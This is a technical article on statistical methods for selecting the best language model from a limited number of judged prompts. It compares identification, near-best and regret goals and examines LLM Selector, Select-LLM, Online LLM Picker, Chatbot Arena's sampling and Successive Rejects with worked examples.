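A procedure that always identifies the best model on its pool of prompts can still choose the wrong model for future prompts. Suppose two models have population win rates of 0.60 and 0.55, with the draw rates used in the example below, and the team has only 200 prompts. If the two models' verdicts are independent, the worse model will have the higher win rate on about 13% of such pools, so the procedure will choose the wrong model about 13% of the time.

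*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". It covers 22 models tested on questions with right and wrong answers, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), the usual test, which treats every observation as a separate unit, supports conclusions about the questions in the benchmark but not about new ones.

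A team that will answer next year's customer questions needs to compare models on the population of prompts. The pool is the right target when it contains every prompt the model will handle, as with a fixed archive of documents to summarize. Durmazkeser and colleagues consider this second case, in which the team judges the models' answers to a few prompts, picks a model and uses it for the rest of the pool.

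### Three models and one baseline

A small example shows how much the choice of goal can matter. Models A, B and C each face the same baseline, and every verdict is independent of the others. (Comparing the models on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed.) If w and d are a model's probabilities of a win and a draw, its win rate is μ = w + d/2 as before, and the variance of a single verdict is

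σ² = w + d/4 − μ²

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win rate μ | Variance σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.1900 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.1975 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.1600 |

Suppose the team wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.025 around each win rate. With h for that margin, each model needs

n = (1.96σ/h)²

comparisons. This is about 1,168 for A, 1,214 for B and 983 for C, or 3,365 in all.

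To pick the better of A and B, the team needs only A's observed average to come out ahead. Zouhar and colleagues use the normal approximation for this probability:

P(A comes out ahead of B) ≈ Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ²_A/n_A + σ²_B/n_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and it reaches 0.95 at z = 1.645. With equal numbers of comparisons, a 95% chance of picking A requires

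n = 1.645² × (0.1900 + 0.1975) / 0.05² ≈ 420

for each model. The same calculation for A and C, with a gap of 0.30, gives between 10 and 11. The team could therefore drop C after roughly ten comparisons and spend about 850 in all, a quarter of what the precise table costs.

With 420 comparisons each, A's 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.64 and B's is about 0.51 to 0.59. The intervals overlap, but the team still picks the right model 95% of the time.

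Comparing 850 with 3,365 overstates the advantage of identification, however, because the 3,365 comparisons also make the choice of best model more reliable. A team that runs all of them for the precise table will see A ahead of B 99.7% of the time. Identifying the best model with the same reliability would take about 1,190 comparisons each for A and B and a few dozen for C, which is still 28% fewer than the table requires. That reduction comes entirely from C, and it would be much larger with 18 weak models instead of one.

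Picking the right model also takes fewer comparisons than showing that it is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between A and B at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 1,220 comparisons of each.

The normal approximation is good for averages of 420 verdicts but rough for averages of ten, which can take only 21 values. The formula gives a chance of about 1.0% that C's average over ten comparisons beats A's average over 420, while counting the possible combinations of ten verdicts gives about 1.4%. This risk lowers the overall chance of picking A to about 94%. Another ten comparisons of C would nearly eliminate the risk.

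A more serious problem is that the team does not know the true gaps, so it cannot know in advance that ten comparisons are enough for C. If it gives every model ten comparisons and then drops the lowest, it will drop A about 4% of the time. Waiting until each model has 30 comparisons reduces this to less than 0.3% and takes only 20 more comparisons of C, because A and B need that many anyway.

The numbers above apply when prompts are drawn from an unlimited population. If the team cared only about a pool of 1,000 prompts, and the gap on that pool were also 0.05, about 296 comparisons each would be enough to choose between A and B. Sampling n of N prompts without repeats multiplies the variance of an average by (N − n)/(N − 1), because each judged prompt leaves less of the pool unknown.

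### How Chatbot Arena divides its votes

A public leaderboard has good reason to want the whole table. Its readers have different budgets and needs, so the model in eighth place may be the best one that a particular reader can use. Chiang and colleagues designed Chatbot Arena's 2024 sampling rule with this in mind. They wanted to estimate the "win matrix", which holds the true win rate for every pair of models, and they chose the next pair a with a probability proportional to

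√(Σₐ/nₐ) − √(Σₐ/(nₐ + 1))

Here nₐ is the number of votes the pair already has, and Σₐ is the estimated variance for its entry in the matrix. Each square root is proportional to the width of a confidence interval, so the difference between them is proportional to how much one more vote should narrow the interval. If two pairs have the same variance, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be shown next as a pair with 400.

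The rule does not depend on how close either model is to the top of the leaderboard. A pair of models at the bottom gets the same priority for the next vote as a pair at the top if the two pairs have the same variance and vote count. This helps to estimate every win rate precisely, but a search for the best model would soon stop comparing the bottom two.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated votes generated from Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win matrix to a precision of 0.2, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed by random sampling. It needed 16,400 votes to estimate the strengths to a precision of 0.3, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed by random sampling. These results concern precision, so they do not show how quickly the rule would find the best model.

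Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, now describes a simpler scheme. Every public model typically has the same chance of appearing, though Arena makes adjustments such as sampling new or leading models more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the scores.

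Someone looking for the best model would also give extra votes to the leaders, but Arena has given a different reason for doing so, which is that it improves the experience of visitors. Its other recent changes serve the table as a whole. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that since March the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two randomly sampled models, and that it began counting those votes in May. The stated benefits are narrower confidence intervals and ranks that settle sooner. (These votes contain no draws, because Arena leaves out any comparison where the visitor skips the vote.)

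Arena also uses the confidence intervals to show a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank the model could have given all the intervals, and Arena considers two models tied if their spreads overlap. If it applied this rule to the win rates of A and B after 420 comparisons each, it would call them tied. That is reasonable for readers who want to know what can be concluded from the data, but a team that must choose one of the two should still take the one with the higher observed win rate.

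### How much a wrong choice costs

Identification probability does not reflect how much worse a wrongly chosen model is than the best one. Suppose A is the best model, B's win rate is 0.05 lower than A's, and C's is 0.30 lower. One procedure returns A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while another returns A 90% of the time and C otherwise. The second has the higher identification probability, but the win rate of the model it returns is on average 0.03 below A's, compared with 0.01 for the first.

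Real datasets differ in this way too. Durmazkeser and colleagues looked at the budgets at which LLM Selector found the best model in 80% of runs. In the worst 5% of runs, the returned model's win rate was at least 2.1 points below the best model's on a set of medical questions, and at least 12.5 points below on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench.

Identification probability is also very hard to raise when two models are nearly equal, which is when the choice matters least. Suppose B wins 49% of the time, draws 20% and loses 31%, so its win rate is 0.59 instead of 0.55. Picking A over B with 95% probability would then take more than 10,000 comparisons of each. With 420 each, the team would pick A only 63% of the time, but a wrong pick would lower the win rate by just one point.

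*Simple regret* takes the size of the mistake into account. It is the average difference between the best model's win rate and that of the model returned:

r = E[μ* − μ_î] = Σᵢ Δᵢ P(î = i)

In the original example, 420 comparisons each for A and B give a simple regret of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is the probability of choosing the wrong model times the gap in win rate. If B's win rate is 0.59 instead, simple regret is 0.37 × 0.01 = 0.0037. The expected loss is about a tenth of a percentage point higher, even though the probability of identifying the best model has fallen from 95% to 63%. With 420 comparisons each and similar variances, simple regret peaks at about half a percentage point of win rate, when the gap is about 0.023. It is lower at smaller gaps because a wrong choice loses less, and at larger gaps because a wrong choice is less likely. A team choosing between two models can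 therefore limit its expected loss without knowing the gap.

Xie and colleagues use simple regret as their main measure. On several benchmarks, their method often brought it close to zero with 1% to 2% of the resources needed for a full evaluation. A value close to zero can also mean that the method returned a model almost as good as the best one.

Simple regret is an average, so it can hide rare large errors. A procedure that returns a model 0.30 behind the best once in 100 runs has nearly the same simple regret as one that is always 0.003 behind. Durmazkeser and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the gap for this reason. But once a method finds the best model in at least 95% of runs, that figure is zero, however bad the remaining runs are. Simple regret also assumes that losing two points is twice as bad as losing one.

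Another option is the near-best guarantee, under which any model within a margin δ of the best counts as a success. The team then tries to maximize

P(μ_î ≥ μ* − δ)

With a margin of 0.05, both A and B are acceptable, so the team only has to avoid C. With ten comparisons of each model, it would do so about 98% of the time.

The team should set the margin before the results come in, because the choice can change which method looks better. On AlpacaEval, LLM Selector needed 7% more judged prompts than the best alternative to get within 1 point of the best model, but 31% fewer to get within 2.5 points. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), which studies prompts that arrive one at a time, reports margins from 2.5% down to 0.1%. Both studies count the prompts needed for every run to land within the margin, which is a strict standard because one unlucky run can determine the result.

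A team can also ask for the *top k* models, either ranked or as an unordered set. This is useful for screening 20 models with a cheap judge before experts compare the best three. The difficulty depends mostly on the gap between the last model included and the first one left out. In the example, B leads C by 0.25, so 20 comparisons of each model identify the top two about 96% of the time. If third and fourth place were nearly level, finding the top three could be harder than finding the best model. An older alternative, which Zouhar and colleagues trace to Shanti Gupta's 1965 work, returns a set that contains the best model with a chosen probability. The set grows when the leaders are hard to separate.

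For A, B and C, the goals compare as follows.

| Goal | Comparisons in all | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every win rate to within 0.025 | 3,365 | 95% for each interval |
| The best model | 850 | 94% |
| The top two, in any order | 60 | 96% |
| A model within 0.05 of the best | 30 | 98% |

### When precise win rates are still needed

Sometimes a team needs to know how much better one model is than another. If A costs twice as much to run as B, a lead of 0.05 may be worth paying for and a lead of 0.01 may not. Estimating the gap between A and B to within 0.025 takes about 2,400 comparisons of each model, nearly six times as many as picking A. A team deciding whether to replace its current model also needs to know whether the improvement justifies switching. Teams that publish their results, or expect prices or their list of acceptable models to change, may also want a good estimate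 for every candidate.

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) choose benchmark questions to make the confidence interval for each model's accuracy as narrow as possible. Their method matches the interval widths of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer questions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that most methods designed for precise estimates are a poor fit for comparing two models, because the aim there is to find the better model, not to measure its win rate accurately.

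A search for the best model is a poor substitute for such estimates. It leaves weak models with very wide intervals, and the winner's observed win rate tends to be too high because luck helped it win. If all 20 of the team's candidates were exactly as good as the baseline, with draws on 20% of prompts, and each received 50 independent comparisons, the leader would typically show a win rate of about 0.62, although its true rate would be 0.50.

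The team can avoid this by testing the chosen model again on new prompts. In the example, finding A takes about 850 comparisons and measuring its win rate to within 0.025 takes another 1,168. The total of 2,018 is well below the 3,365 needed to measure all three.

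## Choosing which prompts to judge

Some prompts are more useful than others for finding the best model. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' example with o3 as the baseline, an evaluator who knew in advance on which prompts two close candidates would get different verdicts could judge 617 prompts instead of 1,372. Evaluators can't know this in advance, but a program can compare the candidates' answers before anyone judges them and guess which prompts will lead to different verdicts.

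LLM Selector, which Durmazkeser and colleagues published in October 2025, does this for wins, draws and losses. It grew out of Model Selector, a method for choosing among classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and whose answers are either right or wrong. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) tested Model Selector on more than 1,500 classifiers and found that it needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best classifier.

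### How LLM Selector updates its probabilities

Before judging starts, the baseline and every candidate answer every prompt in the pool. The judge then takes one prompt at a time and compares each candidate's answer with the baseline's, giving each candidate a win, draw or loss. LLM Selector uses these verdicts to update the probability that each candidate is the best, and uses the new probabilities to choose the next prompt. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest win rate on the judged prompts.

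The update assumes that the best candidate, whichever it is, loses to the baseline with probability e_loss and draws with probability e_draw. It therefore wins with probability e_win = 1 − e_loss − e_draw. These probabilities are the same for every prompt, and the verdicts are independent. If candidate i has Wᵢ wins, Dᵢ draws and Lᵢ losses so far, and all candidates started with equal probabilities, then

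P(i is best | verdicts) ∝ e_win^Wᵢ × e_draw^Dᵢ × e_loss^Lᵢ

Suppose e_loss is 0.2 and e_draw is 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for a win. Three candidates each start with a probability of one third.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the first prompt | Win | Draw | Loss |
| Probability of being best | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Verdict on the second prompt | Draw | Win | Loss |
| Product | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
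| Probability of being best | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.34, gives the last row. A and B are equal because each has one win and one draw, and the order of the verdicts doesn't affect the result.

If all three candidates draw on a prompt, every probability is multiplied by 0.3, so the probabilities are unchanged after the division. A draw changes them only when another candidate wins or loses on the same prompt. Tang and colleagues found that draws are most common on easy prompts, so a single draw probability for all prompts is unrealistic. But the only harm from a prompt so easy that every candidate draws is the wasted effort of judging it.

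### What a draw is worth in the update

Compared with a loss, a win multiplies a candidate's probability by e_win/e_loss and a draw multiplies it by e_draw/e_loss, before the division. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. The value of a draw as a share of a win is

ln(e_draw/e_loss) / ln(e_win/e_loss)

In the example this is ln(1.5)/ln(2.5), or about 0.44. A draw is therefore worth slightly less in the update than in the win rate, where it counts as exactly half a win. The two agree only if

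e_draw² = e_loss × e_win

With e_loss at 0.2, that requires an e_draw of about 0.312. The difference between 0.30 and 0.312 is too small to matter much, but other settings can make the update differ greatly from the win rate.

The formula also leaves out how well the other candidates did. LLM Selector calculates the probability that A is best from how likely the best model would be to get A's verdicts. It doesn't account for how likely B's verdicts would be if B were second best. As a result, the candidates' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their counts, regardless of how many prompts produced those differences.

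This makes the probabilities too extreme. In the previous section's example of two candidates, the leader was five wins ahead after 100 prompts. LLM Selector gave it a 93% probability of being best, while a normal approximation gave 79%. With the same five-win lead after 10,000 prompts, LLM Selector would still give 93%, but the normal approximation would give about 53%, because such a small lead over so many prompts could easily be luck.

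A more detailed model of the candidates can help, at least for classifiers. *Consensus Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, 2025) describes CODA, a method that models how classifiers, categories and examples are related, and uses agreement and disagreement among the classifiers to choose which examples to label. On 26 tasks, it cut the labeling needed to find the best classifier by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. Those tasks have categories and correct labels, so the result does not apply directly to draws against a baseline.

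### Predicting which prompt will help

LLM Selector measures the remaining uncertainty by the *entropy* of the probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all candidates are equally likely to be best and zero when one is certain to be. For A, B and C, it starts at 1.58 bits and falls to 1.40 after the two prompts above. The next prompt should be the one expected to reduce entropy the most.

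That expectation depends on verdicts that haven't been collected yet. It is easier to compute in Model Selector, because the correct label must come from a fixed list of categories, and Okanovic and colleagues treat the candidates' own predictions as equally plausible labels. But when 20 language models can each get a win, draw or loss, one prompt has about 3.5 billion possible combinations of verdicts.

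LLM Selector replaces those combinations with ten, one from each of its "weak judges", which are programs that need little compute and compare answers by their word sequences. Each weak judge predicts a verdict for every candidate on every unjudged prompt. For each prompt, LLM Selector calculates what the entropy would be if each weak judge in turn were right, and averages the ten results. It then sends the prompt with the lowest average to the real judge. Durmazkeser and colleagues stopped at ten because further weak judges mostly repeated the verdicts of the existing ones.

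The next table shows the calculation for one weak judge after the two prompts above, when the probabilities are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

| Predicted verdicts for A, B and C | New probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Win, loss, loss | 0.66, 0.27, 0.07 | 1.17 |
| Win, win, loss | 0.47, 0.47, 0.05 | 1.24 |
| The same for all three | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 1.40 |
| Loss, loss, win | 0.38, 0.38, 0.25 | 1.56 |

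The first prompt is the best choice because it would separate the two leaders. The second would nearly rule out C, which is slightly less useful, and the third would not help.

The last row shows a weakness of LLM Selector. A prompt on which C beats the baseline and both leaders lose would be useful, since it might show that the team is about to reject a good model. But it would raise the entropy, so LLM Selector ranks it below a prompt that gives the team no information. A full calculation would weight every combination of verdicts by its probability, and the expected entropy could then never exceed the current entropy. LLM Selector instead treats each of ten predictions as certain, so its estimate can exceed the current entropy, and it favors prompts expected to confirm the current leaders. If the best model starts badly by chance, this bias could delay its recovery.

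Choosing one prompt at a time is also a simplification, because the best set of 50 prompts might not contain the best single prompt. Okanovic and colleagues cite a proof that this method is close to the best possible for a simple model like theirs, but the proof does not cover the weak judges' errors.

A weak judge's bad predictions do less damage here than in a method that counts its verdicts as evidence. The probabilities change only when the real judge gives a verdict, so a bad prediction mainly leads to choosing a less useful prompt. The parameters, however, can change without a verdict from the real judge.

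### Tuning the parameters

LLM Selector needs values of e_loss and e_draw before the first real verdict, so it chooses them using only the weak judges' verdicts. It runs the whole selection on these verdicts many times for each pair of values on a grid, and keeps the pair with the highest identification probability, which is the share of runs that return the best model. The chosen values are not meant to estimate how often the best model actually loses or draws.

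Okanovic and colleagues' method has one parameter, ε, which represents the best classifier's error rate, but they found that setting it to the true rate can work poorly. If the best classifier is right 90% of the time, the true ε is 0.1, which makes each correct prediction count nine times as much as a mistake, so a few early labels can decide the result too soon. A larger ε makes each update smaller. They chose ε in a trial run that used the candidates' own predictions as stand-in labels, and the result was within 0.01 of the value they would have chosen with the true labels.

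LLM Selector's tuned values are conservative too. On AlpacaEval, the best candidate had a win rate of 97.64%, which would make a win at least 41 times as likely as a loss, but the tuned values make it only twice as likely.

| Benchmark | e_loss | e_draw | e_win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| MT-Bench | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| MediQA | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
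| Flickr30k | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Bingo | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Some of these values have strange consequences. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a draw counts as much as a win, so the probabilities depend only on how often a candidate loses. On MT-Bench and MediQA, a draw counts about 0.70 times as much as a win. On Flickr30k, a win and a loss count the same, so the candidates with the fewest draws get the highest probabilities. On Bingo, a loss raises a candidate's probability three times as much as a win does, so the update, taken literally, favors the candidates that lose most often.

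Models X and Y, from the earlier discussion of draws, show how large this effect can be. Out of 100 prompts, X had 30 wins, 60 draws and 10 losses, and Y had 62 wins and 38 losses. With the values from the worked example, the odds favor Y by about 147 to 1. With the Arena-Hard values, they favor X by about 268 million to 1. LLM Selector would still return Y, because it makes its final choice by win rate, and Y's is 0.62 to X's 0.60. But the odds would have favored X so heavily, long before the 100th prompt, that LLM Selector's choice of prompts would have done little to separate the two.

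The probabilities are therefore best regarded as a device for choosing prompts. A team should not read them as its chance of having found the best model or use them to decide when to stop. LLM Selector has no stopping rule of its own. (With only two models, prompt choice can be combined with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever one stops.)

### Results on six benchmarks

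Durmazkeser and colleagues tested LLM Selector on 151 language models and six benchmarks. Four benchmarks contain only text: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench (multi-turn conversations) and MediQA (medical questions). The other two, Flickr30k and Bingo, combine images and text. GPT-4 judged the responses on the text benchmarks, and Prometheus-Vision, which can read images, judged those on the other two. The researchers treated these verdicts as the truth, so the "best" model was the one the judges favored, and any bias in the judges could affect which model that was.

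The researchers compared LLM Selector with five rivals:

- Random picks any unjudged prompt.
- Bradley-Terry fits strength scores to the verdicts so far and then picks the prompt that should reduce entropy most.
- Most Draws picks the prompt with the most predicted draws.
- Uncertainty picks the prompt where the predicted wins, draws and losses are most evenly mixed.
- Confidence picks the prompt where they are least mixed.

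All except Random use the weak judges, and only Bradley-Terry takes account of verdicts already seen.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Prompts in each pool | Judged prompts saved at 100% identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 68 | 400 | 58.33% |
| MediQA | 9 | 140 | 50.40% |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 60 | 40.00% |
| AlpacaEval | 53 | 700 | About none |
| Flickr30k | 51 | 500 | About none |
| Bingo | 31 | 600 | About none |

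The savings are relative to the best rival on each benchmark. This comparison is demanding because the best rival varied by benchmark, and a team would not know in advance which to use. Bradley-Terry did well on AlpacaEval but not elsewhere, and Confidence did well on Bingo but poorly on most other benchmarks. LLM Selector was never far behind the best method, which may matter more to a team than the largest saving.

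Three of the six benchmarks showed no real gain at 100% identification, though, including the two whose tuned parameters make the least sense. Six benchmarks are too few to tell whether the odd parameters caused this. Those two are also the two benchmarks with images, and they used a different judge.

Results were similar when the goal was only to find a near-best model. On Arena-Hard, LLM Selector needed about 60% fewer judged prompts than the best rival to pick a model within 1 or 2.5 points of the best win rate in every run. (The conference abstract gives a maximum saving of 62.50%, but the largest in the detailed results is 59.62%.) It did worse than the best rival on AlpacaEval when the margin was 1 point. With a margin of 5 points, it needed 6.00% more prompts on Bingo and saved none on MediQA.

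With smaller budgets, LLM Selector could choose a model well behind the best one. When it had enough judged prompts to find the best model on Arena-Hard in 80% of runs, its worst 5% of runs returned a model at least 11.75 points behind. With enough prompts for 90%, that gap was still 8.13 points. The rival methods did worse with the 80% budget, at 12.87 to 14.12 points. On AlpacaEval, however, LLM Selector's gap at 80% was 4.57 points, while Confidence and Bradley-Terry both stayed below 4.

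The candidates on these benchmarks also varied widely in quality, with win rates on Arena-Hard from 5.20% to 84.70%. Many of the models date from 2023 and early 2024. A team comparing 20 current models of similar quality may not save the same share of its judging.

### Why chosen prompts give biased win rates

LLM Selector returns the candidate with the highest win rate on the judged prompts, but those prompts are not a random sample of the pool. All candidates face the same prompts, so selecting harder ones lowers every candidate's win rate but need not change their order. Skipping prompts where two candidates would get the same verdict doesn't harm the comparison between them either, since those prompts add nothing to the difference. However, choosing among the prompts where their verdicts differ can bias the comparison.

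Suppose two finalists, A and B, are tested on a pool of 1,000 prompts with no draws, and their verdicts differ on 500. On 200 of those 500, the answers look very different, so the weak judges predict different verdicts. B does better on 110 of these and A on 90. On the other 300, the answers look nearly the same, but one contains a mistake, such as a wrong date. A does better on 170 of these and B on 130. A is better over the whole pool, by 260 prompts to 240.

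If the team uses the weak judges to select the 200 visibly different prompts first and stops there, it will pick B every time it repeats the procedure, because nothing in the selection is random. A team that judged 200 prompts at random would pick A about two times in three. The bias disappears once the team has judged the whole pool, but by then choosing prompts has not reduced the number of judgments.

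The experiments suggest that LLM Selector found the best model before the pool ran out despite this problem, at least on those six benchmarks, but they do not show that the problem will be harmless with other models. Weak judges that compare word sequences are likely to miss differences in accuracy, and these can be the most important differences in a field such as medicine or law.

Statisticians usually correct for uneven sampling by weighting each observation by 1/q, where q is its chance of selection. LLM Selector always takes the prompt with the lowest expected entropy, so the other prompts have no chance of selection at that step, and weighting can't replace the missing judgments. A team that also wants to know the winner's actual win rate should judge it on a separate random sample.

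### Reference answers instead of verdicts

In May 2026, Durmazkeser and colleagues published Select-LLM, which applies the same idea to questions with a written reference answer. The team obtains one reference answer for each chosen prompt, and a program scores every candidate by how closely its answer matches. The method uses no baseline model, wins or draws. The program can check for an exact match or a correct mathematical result, or it can measure overlap with a metric such as ROUGE, which counts shared word sequences.

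Select-LLM multiplies a candidate's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is the candidate's score on a prompt and τ controls how cautious the update is. After several prompts, the probability depends only on the candidate's total score. The candidate with the highest probability therefore always has the highest average score, unlike in the case of X and Y. With scores of 1, 1/2 and 0 for a win, draw and loss, the formula would also make a draw worth exactly half a win, though Select-LLM's tests did not cover such verdicts.

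To choose a prompt, Select-LLM compares the candidates' answers directly. If pⱼ is the probability that candidate j is best, and s(j, k) is the similarity between the answers of j and k to a prompt, it picks the prompt that minimizes

Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ s(j, k)

If the three candidates have probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, a difference between the two leaders' answers counts almost four times as much as an equal difference between either leader's answer and the third candidate's. The formula doesn't need weak judges, because the candidates' disagreements are visible in their answers.

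Durmazkeser and colleagues approximate a prompt's expected information by replacing the logarithm in the exact formula with a quadratic, treating the exponential as a straight line, and assuming that answers which differ from each other also differ in similarity to the unknown reference. They checked the approximation on artificial answers made of eight zeros and ones, where they could calculate the information exactly. Using it to choose among 100 prompts, they picked the best one 84% to 100% of the time and one of the top five at least 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy is harder to check on real text, where two answers can differ greatly in wording and still be equally close to the reference.

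Select-LLM was tested more broadly than LLM Selector, on 23 datasets and 156 models, with 1,000 runs per dataset and five rival strategies. On every dataset, it needed fewer reference answers than the best rival to identify the best model in all runs. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian-to-English translation to 81.8% on news summaries scored with ROUGE. To identify near-best models, it needed fewer answers in 68 of 69 comparisons, by up to 84.78%, and 0.45% more in the other one.

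Select-LLM's early mistakes could also be large. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the worst 5% of its runs returned a model at least 14.4% below the best score when the budget was large enough to identify the best model 70% of the time. The five other methods were within 2.6% at the same budget. At the budget for 80% identification, Select-LLM's gap had fallen to 2.2%. Durmazkeser and colleagues describe an exploratory phase in which Select-LLM first picks the prompts on which the candidates agree least, and success then depends on how the best model happens to do on those few prompts.

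These results come from reference answers that the researchers treated as reliable. Durmazkeser and colleagues state that they did not study human preferences or language-model judges. One reference answer is enough to score any number of candidates, whereas LLM Selector's judge must give a separate verdict on each. But an expert can take much longer to write a good reference answer than to compare two finished ones, and an open request, such as one for a letter of complaint, may have many good answers with little wording in common.

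### Prompts that arrive one at a time

When customers' questions arrive one by one, a team has no pool to choose from and must decide whether to pay for a reference answer to each question before seeing the next. *Which LLM to pick?*, by some of the same researchers, describes Online LLM Picker, a method for this setting. Like Select-LLM, it uses reference answers and similarity scores.

For each new prompt, the method calculates a probability q of requesting the reference answer. It treats each candidate's answer in turn as the reference, scores all the candidates against it, and computes the variance of the scores, giving more weight to candidates that are more likely to be best. It then multiplies the largest variance by the current entropy, scaled to between 0 and 1. As a result, q is high when the candidates disagree and the best model is still uncertain.

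The method then decides at random, with probability q, whether to buy the reference answer. If it does, it divides each candidate's error on that prompt by q before adding it to the candidate's total. A prompt with a 20% chance of selection therefore counts five times, to stand for similar prompts that the method skipped. On average, the totals match what they would have been if the team had bought every reference answer. LLM Selector can't make this correction because its choice of prompts is fixed. The correction adds noise, since a prompt with a 1% chance of selection would count 100 times. To limit this, the method sets a minimum for q that shrinks over time, except on prompts where the candidates' answers show no useful disagreement.

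The study used 10 datasets and more than 130 models, with 500 runs for each dataset and budget. Online LLM Picker needed up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than the best of four competing methods to find the best model in every run. It also reduced regret by factors of 1.01 to 2.51. Regret is the total quality lost over the stream by using the method's current choice instead of the best model, so early mistakes count even if the final choice is right.

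The savings look smaller when compared with the total number of prompts in each stream. To reach 100% identification, the method needed reference answers for 13% of the prompts on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and 84% on one of the long-form question sets. The share was above 70% on five of the ten datasets. On grammar correction it was 74%, compared with 74.5% for the best competing method. When identifying near-best models, the method did worse than the best competing method in two cases, both with a margin of 2.5%. It needed 28% more reference answers on calculus problems and 20% more on SQuAD.

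### The cost of judging every candidate

LLM Selector chooses which prompts to judge, but not which models to compare on them. For each prompt it picks, the judge must compare every candidate's answer with the baseline's, even if the candidate has lost nearly every comparison so far. In bandit terms, it pulls every arm each round, so it cannot sample promising arms more often than weak ones. On Arena-Hard, each prompt required 68 verdicts. The team with 20 candidates and a budget of 1,000 judgments can judge only 50 prompts this way.

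Removing weak candidates could save as many verdicts as choosing prompts well. If the team dropped 17 of its 20 models halfway through a fixed set of prompts, it would need 42.5% fewer verdicts, even with prompts picked at random. Tolochinsky and colleagues choose one model and one question at a time so that clearly inferior models do not use up the budget.

Generating the answers adds to the work of judging them. LLM Selector and Select-LLM need every candidate's answer to every prompt in the pool before they can choose the first prompt to judge. With 3,000 prompts, 20 candidates and a baseline, that is 63,000 answers, of which the judge in LLM Selector would see 1,050.

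*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) addresses a related problem, choosing test questions to measure one model's performance accurately rather than to find the best of several. Its results suggest that some of those answers may be unnecessary. A second, smaller model can guide the choice without being updated, and the method could choose good questions without first running the model under test. Choosing between close candidates this way is harder, because the useful prompts are the ones on which those candidates differ. A first pass with a small model might still narrow 3,000 prompts to a few hundred before all 20 models have to answer them.

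## Choosing which models to keep evaluating

A team can drop weak candidates early and spend the rest of the budget on the others, whereas LLM Selector judges every candidate to the end. The simplest way is to score each candidate separately, for example by its win rate against a common baseline, so the team doesn't have to compare candidates directly with each other. Most methods of this kind use a budget fixed in advance, though the one by Xie and colleagues can also determine when to stop.

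### Successive Rejects

Audibert and colleagues introduced the standard method, Successive Rejects, in 2010. In each round, every remaining model gets the same number of new comparisons, and then the model with the lowest average score over all its comparisons so far drops out. The last model left is the recommendation.

The lengths of the rounds depend only on the number of models, K, and the budget, n. When a round with s models ends, each of them has had a total of

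nₛ = (n − K) / (L × s)

comparisons, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). The extra 1/2 accounts for the winner, which gets as many comparisons as the runner-up.

Suppose the team with 20 models doubles its budget to 2,000 judgments. L is about 3.10, so the first model drops out after each model has had 32 comparisons. The last two models receive 320 each, compared with 100 each under an equal split. The whole procedure uses 1,989 comparisons and needs the same number of answers from the candidates, whereas LLM Selector needed 60,000 answers in the example with 3,000 prompts.

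The reason for dividing by s is that the early rounds can afford to be short. With s models left, at least one of them must rank s-th or lower in true win rate, since only s − 1 models rank higher. The best model drops out only if its average is the lowest, so it would have to do no better than that weaker model. The weaker model trails it by at least Δ₍ₛ₎, the gap of the s-th best model, and preventing the mistake takes a number of comparisons of order 1/Δ₍ₛ₎². Audibert and colleagues measure the difficulty of the whole problem by

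H₂ = the largest value of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎² over all models i

so 1/Δ₍ₛ₎² is never more than H₂/s. Making the number of comparisons proportional to 1/s therefore guarantees the same minimum protection in every round. Adding up the risks gives

P(error) ≤ (K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−(n − K)/(L × H₂))

Suppose the 20 candidates are A and B from the earlier example, with win rates of 0.60 and 0.55, and 18 models like C, with win rates of 0.30. The 18 weak models almost always drop out first. By the normal approximation, the team then picks A 92% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, compared with 79% under an equal split. Reaching 95% takes about 2,620 comparisons, or 8,400 under an equal split. The error bound is much looser. H₂ is 800 here, so the bound is above 1 at 2,000 comparisons, which makes it uninformative, and it falls to 5% only at about 20,400.

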